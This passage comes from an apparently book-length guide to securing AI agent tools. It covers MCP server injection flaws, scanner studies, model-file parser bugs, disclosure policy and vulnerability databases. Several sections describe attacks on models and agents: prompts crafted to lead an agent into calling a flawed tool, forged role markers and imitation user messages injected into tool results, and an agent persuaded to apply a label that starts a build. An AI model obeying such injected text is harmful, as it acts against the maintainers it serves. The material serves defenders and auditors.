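The unsafe version builds a line of text containing the title and passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Most titles cause no harm. But if the title is "Crash on start; screenshot attached", the shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command and tries to run a program called "screenshot". That program probably doesn't exist, so the only result is an error message. If a stranger put the name of a real program after the semicolon, the shell would run it with the agent's permissions. This flaw is called command injection.

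A taint analyser would mark the phrase as a source because it is a tool argument, trace it into the command, and report that it reaches a shell unchecked. The argument is untrusted even though the model wrote it, because the model may have copied it from the issue.

In the safe version, Git receives the whole phrase as one value, including the semicolon. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider this the strongest defence because it removes the opportunity for injection. Checking a value against a list of permitted ones works only if the list is right. Even the safe version needs some care, because many programs treat a value that begins with a dash as an option. Here, the text before the phrase prevents that.

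### VIPER-MCP: finding flaws and confirming them

VIPER-MCP is a system that finds possible flaws in MCP servers and then tests whether an agent can trigger them. It covers command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF).

The static stage uses CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, with every tool argument as a source and 367 functions that run commands, open files or make web requests as sinks. An ordinary alert gives only a file and a line, so a second pass works out which tool contains the flawed code. The next stage needs this information because an agent can reach the code only by calling that tool.

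In the second stage, a language model writes a request meant to lead a real agent to call the suspect tool with a harmful value. The agent works with a copy of the server that records whether the value reaches the dangerous function. A model scores the attempt, and the system revises either the wording or the value and tries again. In the large scan, a flaw counted only if the attempt had an observable effect.

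The agents often cleaned up suspicious values before passing them on, for example by escaping quotation marks or substituting an ordinary-looking number. A flawed tool can therefore seem safe when tested only a few times through an agent. A reviewer should also call each tool directly, so that the model can't clean up the input first.

Sun and colleagues ran the system on 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE identifiers by publication. About half were command injections. One of these was in bytebot, a computer-operating agent with 11,000 stars, whose file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a command that ran with administrator rights. In a random sample of 500 servers, the whole process averaged 15 minutes per server, nearly all of it in the agent stage.

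In a separate accuracy test, VIPER-MCP caught 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 that two experts had judged safe. The detection rate is inflated because 67 of the vulnerable servers were the system's own earlier discoveries. The ten it missed had types of flaw it doesn't cover, so it presumably found all 67 again and 53 of the other 63 (84%), which is still good. A commercial scanner that judges servers largely by their tool descriptions caught only 35 of the 130 vulnerable servers, since a description rarely shows how the code handles an argument.

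### Why 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories is not a prevalence rate

The rate is about one flaw per 376 repositories, or 0.27%, but this does not show that more than 99% of MCP servers are safe.

The scan looked for only three types of flaw and didn't count flaws others had already reported. It could confirm a flaw only if the server would start in an isolated environment, and some can't because they depend on outside services. Sun and colleagues also excluded tools meant to run commands, because doing so is their intended function. That is a fair definition of a coding flaw, but a hijacked agent can do plenty of damage with such a tool.

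The number of repositories is also a problem, because the researchers removed clients, documentation and copies but apparently kept abandoned and trivial projects. Including those projects lowers the ratio and makes it less useful for judging the servers users are likely to install. The 106 flaws are best read as a minimum for this collection.

### Why other scans find far more

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 stars, had at least one weakness. Static analysers produced 15,962 findings of 51 types. The most common were missing authorisation (30.4%), exposure of sensitive information (15.9%), missing authentication (15.3%), faulty authentication (7.4%) and SQL injection (6.7%).

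These findings are candidates, and the paper doesn't report how many a person or a test confirmed. They average about 84 per affected server, which suggests many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted 54 of the search rules, and the checks described in the paper established only that the rules ran without errors, not that they were accurate. A rule for missing authorisation is especially hard to get right, because a server that runs on its user's own computer may need no login, and the code often doesn't show where people will run it.

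*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) combined static analysis with manual review. The analyser, MCP-BiFlow, produced 549 groups of candidates from 15,452 repositories, and manual review confirmed 118 flawed paths in 87 servers.

| Study | Servers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | New flaws of three types, confirmed with an agent | 106 flaws |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | Unsafe data flows, confirmed by manual review | 118 flawed paths in 87 servers |
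| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular ones | Scanner findings of 51 types, without reported confirmation | 15,962 findings in 191 servers |

The share of affected servers is under 1% in the first two studies and 86% in the third. Hasan and colleagues reported 7.2% for general vulnerabilities, and TrendAI found 23% in its scan. The figures probably differ mostly because the researchers counted different things and required different amounts of proof, though the popular servers in the smallest sample may also contain more code.

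The studies all found old injection flaws in MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities among 119 CVE records, and most were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution.

VIPER-MCP and MCP-in-SoS differ on which weakness is most common, mainly because VIPER-MCP leaves out authorisation, the largest category in MCP-in-SoS, and SQL injection, the fifth largest. Kumar and colleagues also found that 87% of servers with injection-type weaknesses had weaknesses in a mostly access-control group, which they take to suggest that attackers can chain the two. A high overlap would be expected anyway, because missing authorisation alone appeared in 154 of the 191 affected servers (81%).

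Hou and colleagues also explain that an ordinary analyser may find nothing because it has to recognise where outside data enters, and MCP servers declare their tools in many ways. They read 200 servers by hand, and only 54 of the 100 in Python and 30 of the 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript used the simplest form. Before trusting a clean result, a reviewer should check that the analyser recognised every tool.

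MCP-BiFlow also follows data in the other direction, from outside sources through a tool's result to the model. In one published flaw, text from a server's logs could influence the agent's next tool call. But a web-page reader is meant to return outside text, so an alert about such a path often describes a risk that the rest of the pipeline has to handle.

### Model files

Some agents run a model on their owner's machine instead of using one hosted by an outside company. The program that loads the model parses a large file, which users often download from strangers. A malicious file can do damage during loading, before anyone types a prompt.

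*LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu) collects 60 published flaws in four programs that run models locally: llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI. Malicious model files could trigger 25 of them (42%). Many of these involved GGUF, a common model format whose files begin with numbers that describe the contents, such as the length of each piece of text. A flawed parser uses these numbers to reserve or read memory without checking them against the file.

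The consequences of bad numbers in the input depend partly on the programming language. They could corrupt memory in llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, but usually crashed the program in Ollama, which is written in Go. The fix was often a single check on a number's size.

The same mistake also recurs across projects. llama.cpp had already fixed a flaw in how it handled the declared number of entries in a file, but LocalAI's separate parser lacked the same check. When Sen and colleagues gave LocalAI a file that declared more than four billion entries, it ran out of memory and crashed. Their 33 automated tests took about four minutes in total and revealed seven new flaws across three of the programs. The most serious flaw let an imported model configuration specify any command, which LocalAI would then run to start an MCP server.

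Other model files can contain code. Python's pickle format can run code while a file loads. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and simple descriptions. Some model files also include a message template that the loading program executes, which should happen in a sandbox.

Ollama had a worse flaw in 2026. According to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data-security company Cyera, a model file could list a block of the model's numbers as far larger than it was. Ollama then read past the end of the data into its own memory, which could contain other users' prompts and API keys. It copied what it read into a new model file that an attacker could retrieve. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. The patch compares the listed size with the actual data, and The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected.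 Ollama is written largely in Go, a memory-safe language that normally prevents such reads, so audits need to test for this flaw even in code written in memory-safe languages.

Two Cyera researchers also examined llama.cpp, which many local AI products use as their engine. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten CVEs, including out-of-bounds reads, integer overflows (numbers too large for the space that holds them) and "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Five were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. The two most severe arose when the server unloaded an idle model while another part of the program was still handling a request, which could happen only if the operator had switched on idle unloading. Testing with malformed model files would not have exposed them, because they did not involve model files. Tokarev and Itach found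 them by working out what could happen if two operations overlapped.

### Message templates

A language model receives a conversation as one stream of text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The program that inserts these markers does the reverse of parsing, and it can make the same kind of mistake as a parser.

Korczynski and Korczynski found an input-parsing flaw in their review of 25 AI projects. An application combined users' messages and the developer's system message into one string, with a text marker at the start and end of each, but didn't remove those markers from users' text. A user could therefore type the marker that ends a user message, then the one that begins a system message, and then any instruction, which would reach the model as if it came from the developer.

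Escaping fixes this by changing or removing the markers in users' text, so the text can't end its own message early. The escaping has to match the markers. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests how many markers survive the escaping that a common template tool applies to text for web pages. That escaping changes angle brackets but not square brackets, so it would not have protected the application in the 25-project review, because that application's markers used square brackets.

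Many models use a sturdier arrangement in which the markers are reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that ordinary text should never produce. If a user types the name of a marker, the program should convert it to ordinary text tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) compared prompts with identical text, with and without the reserved tokens for forged markers, and found that much of a forged marker's influence came from the reserved token. The usual fix converts only the tokens that the model's developers have declared special, so a reviewer should check that the list of declared tokens is complete.

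These repairs stop users from forging a real marker, but they don't stop prompt injection. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, show that models also judge who is speaking from the style of the text and from anything that resembles a marker. They put imitation user messages, written in ordinary text, into tool results. In their own set of simple tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). In a standard set of harmful tasks, Claude Opus 5 followed instructions about as often when they were injected (29.7%) as when the user gave them (28.6%).

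Those rates are much higher than in the July test of Claude Code, in which all 720 attempts failed. Edelman and colleagues allowed any text into the tool results without escaping, and they tested models rather than a finished product with its own safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference. Escaping the imitation markers would have weakened their attack. But in other experiments content alone often misled the models, and an outsider's text can also persuade a model without being disguised as the user's. Escaping shows a parser where a message ends, but no parser can make the model ignore an instruction inside the message.

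### What static analysis misses

Taint analysis can show that untrusted text reaches a dangerous function, but not whether the sender had the right to use that function, because the rule granting that right may not be in the code. VIPER-MCP leaves out logins and permissions, and MCP-BiFlow covers them only when they appear as an unsafe data flow.

*ASTELD* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenClaw's control program assumed every connection from the same computer was legitimate. A malicious web page open in the user's browser also connects from that computer, so it could gain access by guessing and take over the agent. The developers' mistake was to trust a connection because of where it came from. The code worked as they intended, so an analyser had no unchecked path to report.

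Code analysis also can't check deployment settings. Padilla points out that you can't tell from source code how a running server enforces access, and registered 68 flaws as GitHub Security Advisories after testing live servers. A taint analyser works only from its lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers, so it may miss a dangerous function in an obscure library or accept a check that doesn't work.

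Design errors are even harder to detect because there may be no faulty line of code to report, as with the document application in the 25-project review. A reviewer needs the threat model to recognise such a flaw.

### How to check an agent's parsing

The first step is to list every parser, including those in dependencies. The list should cover the code that reads the model's tool calls, converts web pages, unpacks archives, builds commands and database queries, assembles messages for the model and, if the model runs locally, loads the model file.

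The reviewer then traces each untrusted source through the code to every parser it reaches. A taint analyser automates most of this tracing, but the reviewer should read each reported path and decide whether the code checks the input adequately. The reviewer can test the analyser by adding a deliberately unsafe tool to a test copy of the code and seeing whether the analyser flags it.

The reviewer then fuzzes the parser, using a program to alter valid inputs by introducing wrong lengths, missing fields, deep nesting, odd characters and very large numbers. The parser should accept or reject each input cleanly. For C and C++ code, the reviewer should also use a memory checker, because a program can read the wrong memory without crashing. For tools that run commands, the test environment should record every program that starts, since an injected command may not cause an error.

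When a parser is unsafe, a structured call is usually a better fix than a text filter. A structured call passes arguments as a list, database values as parameters, and messages to a model as separate fields. A filter that checks a command's text can interpret it differently from the shell that runs it. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* (2026) found this weakness in all but one of the 11 open-source agents it surveyed.

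### The issue-sorting agent's parsers

The issue-sorting agent calls an outside company's model, so it has no model file to load. Suppose the reviewer lists the agent's other parsers and finds these problems.

| Parser | Untrusted input | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| History search | Phrase from an issue's title | The code builds a shell command from it | Pass the arguments as a list |
| Tool-call reader | The model's reply | It accepts extra fields and wrong types | Reject any call that doesn't match the tool's declared inputs |
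| Web-page converter | Linked pages | Deeply nested pages use up its memory | Limit size, depth and time |
| Message builder | Issues, pages and test output | It joins all the text into one string with plain markers | Send separate messages through the model company's interface |

The taint analyser finds the first problem within minutes, and fuzzing finds the second and third. The reviewer finds the fourth by reading the message builder, because a standard analyser doesn't treat a call to a language model as dangerous.

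After the repairs, a semicolon in a title is treated as ordinary text, and an issue can't end its own message early. Its text can still contain instructions the maintainer never wanted the model to follow. The analyser would also have missed the label problem, where a stranger persuades the agent to apply a label that starts a build. The label is valid, the request is well formed, and the token permits it. The action is wrong only because it breaks the maintainer's rule about who may start a build, so the reviewer has to ask for that rule and test it separately.

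## Maintainers' practice: how disclosure policies work in small projects

A security policy explains how to report a flaw in an agent tool to its maintainers before making it public. The best evidence on how these policies work is their text and maintainers' accounts of the reports they receive. Most detailed accounts come from well-known projects such as curl, a tool for transferring data, which probably receive more reports than a small agent tool does.

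### What a usable policy contains

Someone reporting a vulnerability needs to know where to send the report, which versions and problems are in scope, when to expect an answer, and what will happen afterwards. The *Security Policy* of llama.cpp, a volunteer-maintained program that many local AI products use to run models, covers only part of this.

| Element | Purpose | llama.cpp's version |
|---|---|---|
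| Private channel | Keeps the flaw secret while maintainers work on it | A private advisory on GitHub |
| Supported versions | Shows which releases will get a fix | None listed |
| Scope | Shows which problems the maintainers treat as flaws | A list of folders, with exclusions |
| Response times | Lets the reporter plan | At least 90 days for a fix; no time for a first reply |
| Credit | Rewards the reporter | None mentioned |
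| Publication | Tells users that they need to update | No commitment |

Crediting a reporter costs a project nothing, and credit may be the only reward an unpaid reporter gets. Even large companies can easily neglect to disclose a flaw publicly once a fix exists. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid for reports of flaws in their agents, but none issued a CVE or an advisory. People using older versions may therefore never learn that they are exposed.

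Many projects also set conditions for reports. llama.cpp's maintainers require a working demonstration of the flaw and reject reports written entirely by AI. The demonstration requirement is easier to enforce, because a maintainer can run the demonstration but can only guess whether AI wrote the report. Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest that projects consider requiring a proposed patch too. They also warn that AI tools exaggerate severity, partly because the tools lack information about how people have deployed the software.

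A disclosure policy can be very short. The *Security Policy* for Model Context Protocol's Python development kit provides a private channel for reports, which should include a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, its likely impact and, optionally, a fix.

### From private report to advisory

GitHub shows a private reporting form on a project's security page only if the repository's owner has switched it on. When a report arrives, a maintainer tries to reproduce the flaw, then closes the report, asks for more detail or accepts it as a draft GitHub Security Advisory. The maintainers write the fix in a private copy of the code, release the fix, and then publish the advisory, which lists the affected versions and credits the reporter.

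A project shouldn't promise a CVE on the day of the release, because GitHub may not have assigned one yet. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a tool for copying files to cloud storage, says GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A flaw in one project may exist in others that work the same way. According to Model Context Protocol, when someone reports a flaw in one of its official development kits, the maintainers check whether the other kits share it so that they can publish all the fixes together. A small project that has copied code from another should at least tell the other project's maintainers privately about a flaw in that code.

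One or two unpaid maintainers can promise to answer a report, but they can't honestly promise a date for the fix before they know how hard it will be. They also need a generous deadline for answering. The page *vllm-project / vllm* on huntr, a bug bounty site for AI software, lists 13 days to a first response and 21 days to a review for vLLM, a far larger project. A small team can also state when reporters may publish if nobody answers, so users are still warned if a maintainer falls ill or loses interest.

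### Which risks llama.cpp accepts

llama.cpp's maintainers accept vulnerability reports about four parts of the project: the core library, the library that does the calculations, the Python package for GGUF model files, and the server. For the server, they exclude the web interface, experimental features, bugs that only crash or overload it, and features they don't recommend for untrusted environments, such as MCP support. Flaws in outside code that the project includes go to that code's own developers.

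Users of llama.cpp are responsible for most deployment risks. They should run untrusted models in a sandbox, clean untrusted inputs and keep the server off untrusted networks. If they run several models in shared memory, they must keep those models apart. The maintainers state that they don't count any of these topics as a vulnerability in llama.cpp.

Much of this division is reasonable, since volunteers can't make a stranger's model trustworthy or control how a company sets up its network. But the two lists overlap. Suppose a malicious model file makes the parser write to the wrong part of memory. The parser is in a folder that the policy covers, but untrusted models are the user's responsibility, so a maintainer could accept or reject a report of this flaw. The flaws that Sen and colleagues collected show that this case is common. The server has the same problem, because it is in scope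 but users shouldn't expose it to an untrusted network.

A sentence or two in the policy would settle the first case. For example, it could count memory corruption caused by a model file as a flaw, but not harmful text produced by a model.

The maintainers also want reporters to file anything outside the scope as an ordinary public issue. That saves them work, but a serious flaw in the MCP support could become public before anyone fixes it. A small project that gets few reports can take them all privately and decide afterwards whether each one describes a flaw.

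Some scope clauses exclude a whole repository from vulnerability reporting. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its reference servers does this on the grounds that the servers are teaching examples. But developers copy teaching examples, so a flaw in one can spread to real products.

### A flaw or the intended design?

In April 2026, OX Security published a report on stdio, MCP's local transport. With stdio, an application starts an MCP server as a program on the same computer. The application takes the start command from its configuration and passes it to MCP's development kit, which runs it. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, the command runs even if the program is not an MCP server.

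OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical design flaw in MCP that every developer who builds on the official kits inherits. The researchers found applications that let outsiders write the start command. In LangFlow, a tool for building agents, anyone who could reach the server could get a login token without an account, add an "MCP server", and have LangFlow run a command of their choice. OX ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten CVEs.

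OX wanted Anthropic to fix the problem in the kits. As flyingpenguin lists them, its proposals were:

- to run only commands declared in a manifest
- to block high-risk programs by default
- to make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable arguments
- to have marketplaces require signed security manifests

Anthropic declined and, according to OX, called the behaviour "expected". A longer reply, in which Anthropic defends the design as a "secure default", is also available only second-hand. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic issued no separate public statement.

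According to the policy of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, which Anthropic started, a malicious server can already run code because the user has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. The development kit therefore doesn't protect either from the other, and the policy includes a warning that the transport "is not a sandbox". VentureBeat gives the strongest technical argument for this position, which is that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the harmful part one layer down.

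Flowise, another tool for building agents, is the most useful test of the two positions. Its developers allowed only certain programs to run, but OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports that the researchers got around this by using an allowed program to start a different command. flyingpenguin concludes that developers can't solve the problem by filtering. But the example also weakens OX's proposal to block high-risk programs, since a similar list in the official kits could fail the same way. A manifest that fixed the whole command, including its arguments, would be much harder to get around.

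Anthropic seems to be right that the kit works as intended, because its job is to run the command it receives. But the applications did have serious flaws, as OX says, since no reasonable threat model allows strangers to run commands on LangFlow's server. Requiring a "dangerous mode" would still have been an easy way to make developers notice the risk. OX's largest numbers should count for little here, because 150 million downloads measure the software's reach, and a downloaded kit is dangerous only if an application lets outsiders write the command. OX also sells protection against this kind of flaw.

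The makers of coding agents argued instead that there was no vulnerability because the user had to approve the configuration change. OX found that every such tool except Windsurf required this approval at least once. The defence works only if the user can see what the change does, so Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* require any application with one-click installation to show the exact command in full and ask for approval.

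While the two sides disagreed, users waited for fixes. In OX's list of ten CVEs, three had been patched, one had led to a warning, and six were marked only as reported. A small project can avoid some of this disagreement and delay by deciding in advance whose input it trusts. Its policy could state that the owner may run any command through the settings file, but that it is a flaw if anyone else can change that file.

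### More reports than maintainers can handle

| Project | Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| curl, 2026 | More than one a day by May, twice the 2025 rate | About 15% were real vulnerabilities and about 43% ordinary bugs |
| rclone, 2026 | Over 40 in one month, after about 20 in ten years | About 75% contained something worth looking at |
| vLLM on huntr, January to March 2026 | 21 | 1 CVE, 12 "not applicable", 4 duplicates, 2 spam, 1 withdrawn, 1 pending |

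The outcomes look very different partly because the projects count different things. Adding curl's ordinary bugs to its vulnerabilities gives almost 60%, which is closer to rclone's 75%. vLLM's figure may also look worse than it is, because some duplicates could describe real flaws that someone else reported first.

Valid security reports can burden maintainers more than junk ones do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because of junk reports, many written by AI, and moved reporting to GitHub. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl returned to the bounty platform HackerOne in March because GitHub "was not good enough", and that junk has since stopped being a problem. But the number of reports kept rising. Willison quotes Stenberg in May describing "never-before seen" pressure and longer working hours than ever.

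An accurate report can still have little to do with security. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reviews 45 findings from Anthropic's free scanning service. The curl team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided three weren't bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The service's early trial had better results, but it covered only high and critical findings, and outside testers, not the projects' maintainers, judged them.

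Just reading the reports can take more time than a small team has. An ImageMagick maintainer estimated 30 to 60 minutes per report. At that rate, rclone's 40 reports would take 20 to 40 hours. Few unpaid maintainers have that much free time in a month, and they still have to write the fixes.

Several bounty programmes have closed or changed for similar reasons. In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof for reports to its open-source programme, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), but by October it had stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the pause to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. Cost seems an unlikely reason, since ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to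 $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that Google expected its total payouts to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, also paused in 2026. HackerOne said, in an article reposted on longform.social, that open-source projects could no longer fix flaws as fast as people found them. Node.js, which relied on that money, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. vLLM's rewards on huntr, which reached $1,500 in 2024, are now $0.

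A two-person project shouldn't offer money for vulnerability reports. A reward attracts people who send the same machine-written report to many projects, and the maintainers would have to settle arguments about payment as well as fix the flaws.

### Why secrecy before a fix is harder to keep

Coordinated disclosure usually includes an embargo, a period in which the reporter and the maintainers keep the flaw secret. In open source, publishing the fix can end the embargo early, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Working out an attack from that comparison used to take skill and time, but AI agents can now do much of it in minutes.

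Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, saw this happen in 2026. Within about ten minutes of publicly proposing a fix for a path traversal flaw in an OCaml web library, he saw requests to his website that tried to exploit the same kind of flaw. He then tested how much an attacker would need to know. Claude Fable refused to help, but according to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working attack from a vague description in under a minute.

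The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than the experiment, because automated scanners constantly try path traversal on websites and the timing could be a coincidence. In the experiment, though, Madhavapeddy already knew where the flaw was and could tell when the model had succeeded. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" for attackers.

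An embargo can also be long, as it was in 2026 for flaws in the programming language PHP. Willison reproduces the timeline from Wiz Research, which found the first flaw on 19 August using AI models and within two days had confirmed attacks on the website systems Drupal and WordPress. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP acknowledged the reports four weeks later, and the fixes came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report. PHP began work on a fix only after nearly half of that time had passed, and anyone with similar AI tools could have found the same flaws in the meantime.

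Attackers also look for old flaws in agent tools. Pillar Security's *caught in the wild real attack traffic targeting exposed clawdbot gateways* describes attempts to get into installations of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, through login weaknesses that its developers had already fixed. One weakness let anyone in if the owner hadn't set a password or token. The public record of code changes shows that it was fixed on 26 January 2026. The attackers were evidently counting on owners who hadn't updated.

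Sometimes users can't update because the fix isn't in any release. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for projects that had fixed a flaw in their main code but not in their latest release. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the search returned thousands of results. The code change often names the GHSA, which makes the flaw easy for an attacker to find. Nisimi thinks small teams are particularly prone to this problem because they focus on features and neglect the release process. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 41 flaws had similarly been fixed, but the fixes were not yet in an official release.

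### Faster releases or longer secrecy?

If vulnerabilities are hard to keep secret, maintainers can try to release fixes sooner. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy wants faster patches and releases. In October 2026, after a report of one significant flaw, curl's developers brought the next release forward by a few weeks and fixed 21 less serious flaws in it, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

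The argument for a short embargo is strong because an embargo protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. Researchers using the same AI tools now keep finding the same flaws, and attackers can use those tools too.

Releasing fixes quickly has drawbacks, though. OpenClaw's quick first fix for its script approval flaw missed some kinds of script. A fast release also helps only the users who install it, and those who install every new version immediately are more likely to install a malicious one, as the LiteLLM compromise showed.

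Maintainers can take the time they need to write and test a fix while it is private. Once the fix is public, any delay in releasing the new version or publishing the advisory helps attackers. A small project should therefore finish the fix in a private copy of the repository on GitHub, then merge it, release the new version and publish the advisory within the same hour. This takes no more work than doing the three steps a week apart.

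### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it treats companies that sell products, organisations that support open source, and unpaid developers very differently.

Manufacturers have most of the duties. They must have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, and issue security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

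An open-source steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. From December 2027 stewards must have a documented security policy that covers how they handle vulnerabilities, and they must cooperate with the authorities. They also have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in the development. The Act exempts them from its fines.

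Unpaid developers who don't make money from their software have no duties under the Act. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit doesn't change that, nor does contributing code to somebody else's project. But two maintainers who start selling a hosted version of their agent could become manufacturers and take on a manufacturer's duties.

The Act will still affect unpaid projects through the companies that use their code. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Small projects may therefore get more reports from companies, though some should come with a patch.

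### A policy that two people can keep

Suppose two volunteers maintain the issue-sorting agent. They already have a short threat model, so most of the scope clause is written. Both should receive every report, in case one is away. The time limits below are a judgement, and a team that can't meet them should choose longer ones.

> Report security flaws privately, through the form on this repository's security page, not in a public issue. We fix flaws only in the latest release. We treat a problem as a flaw if it lets someone who can only file an issue, comment, or edit a page that an issue links to read our credentials or private data, run commands outside the test environment, change the code, or make the agent apply a label that isn't on its list. We don't count attacks that need access to the owner's account, computer or settings file, and we already know that a stranger's text can make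 the agent post a wrong or silly comment. If you aren't sure, report it privately. Tell us the version and the steps to reproduce the flaw, and include a harmless demonstration. You may use AI, but run the demonstration yourself before you send it. Two volunteers maintain this project. We will answer within 14 days, but we can't promise a date for a fix. You may publish 90 days after your report, or after 30 days if we haven't answered. We will release the fix and publish a GitHub Security Advisory on the same day. We will credit you unless you ask us not to, but we don't pay rewards.

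## Database studies: what advisory records capture and miss

Users who want to know whether an agent tool has flaws usually search a vulnerability database or run a scanner that relies on one. These databases contain hundreds of thousands of advisories, so they are good evidence of how flaws become public. They omit flaws that nobody has found and flaws that maintainers fixed without telling anyone.

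### One flaw in four records

Suppose someone reports that the issue-sorting agent, a Python package on PyPI, builds a shell command from an issue's title. The agent's two maintainers follow their policy by releasing the fix and publishing a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) on the same day. The flaw can then appear in four records.

| Record | Who acts | What they add | Who can learn of the flaw |
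|---|---|---|---|
| Repository advisory | The maintainers | Description, affected and fixed versions, credit | Readers of the project's security page |
| GitHub's reviewed database | GitHub's curators | Exact package name, checked versions and severity | GitHub projects that depend on the package and have alerts switched on |
| CVE | GitHub or another CNA | An identifier that other databases share | Users of most scanners, and Linux distributions |
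| NVD | NIST's analysts, for priority flaws only | Product data and any missing severity score | Users of scanners that rely on NVD data |

A project's GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) at first appears only on the project's security page. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning projects about flawed dependencies, sends no alerts until GitHub's curators have reviewed the advisory. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) explains that the curators match the flaw to the right package, compare the affected versions with the release history, and check for duplicates. Maintainers can help by giving the package's exact name on PyPI, which may differ from the repository's name. If the name is wrong or missing, affected users may never get an alert.

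GitHub reviews advisories only for software in about a dozen package systems, such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript. An agent tool that people install by copying its repository may not be in any of them. Its maintainers can still request a free CVE from GitHub. According to *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, just over half of the 2,903 CVEs GitHub published in 2025 were for software outside the supported systems.

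A CVE makes the flaw visible outside GitHub, and other organisations can add to the record. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed one OpenClaw flaw four days after its CVE came out. The entry at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows that CISA found no known exploitation, no easy way to automate an attack, and partial impact.

### NIST's new priorities

Until 15 April 2026, NIST aimed to give every CVE in the NVD a severity score and a list of affected products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST still lists all other CVEs but doesn't schedule them for analysis, and it put its backlog from before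 1 March 2026 in the same category.

NIST had little choice, because its analysts fell behind in 2025 even though they processed nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that by VulnCheck's count the total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. If NIST processed as many CVEs in 2026 as it did in 2025, it would cover less than half of that total.

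A new agent tool with a few thousand users will rarely belong to any of the three groups unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Its CVE will usually have only the CNA's severity score, because NIST no longer routinely adds a second one. Missing product data is a bigger problem, because many scanners match a CVE to installed software by a standard product name and may miss the flaw if the record has none. A CVE can include a standard product name without NIST's help, as GCVE shows for another OpenClaw flaw. Anyone can also e-mail NIST to ask it to analyse a particular CVE.

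The issue-sorting agent's maintainers should therefore fill in the versions, the type of weakness and the full severity rating themselves, because others might not do it later.

### The wait for GitHub's review

GitHub's review has slowed down too. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, collected all 35,774 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database on 23 September 2026 to look for signs of coding agents in security fixes. In their data, the median wait for review was 0.4 days for repository advisories that entered the database in January 2026, 5.7 days for those that entered in May and 41.4 days for those that entered in September. The true wait may be longer, because these figures leave out advisories still in the queue.

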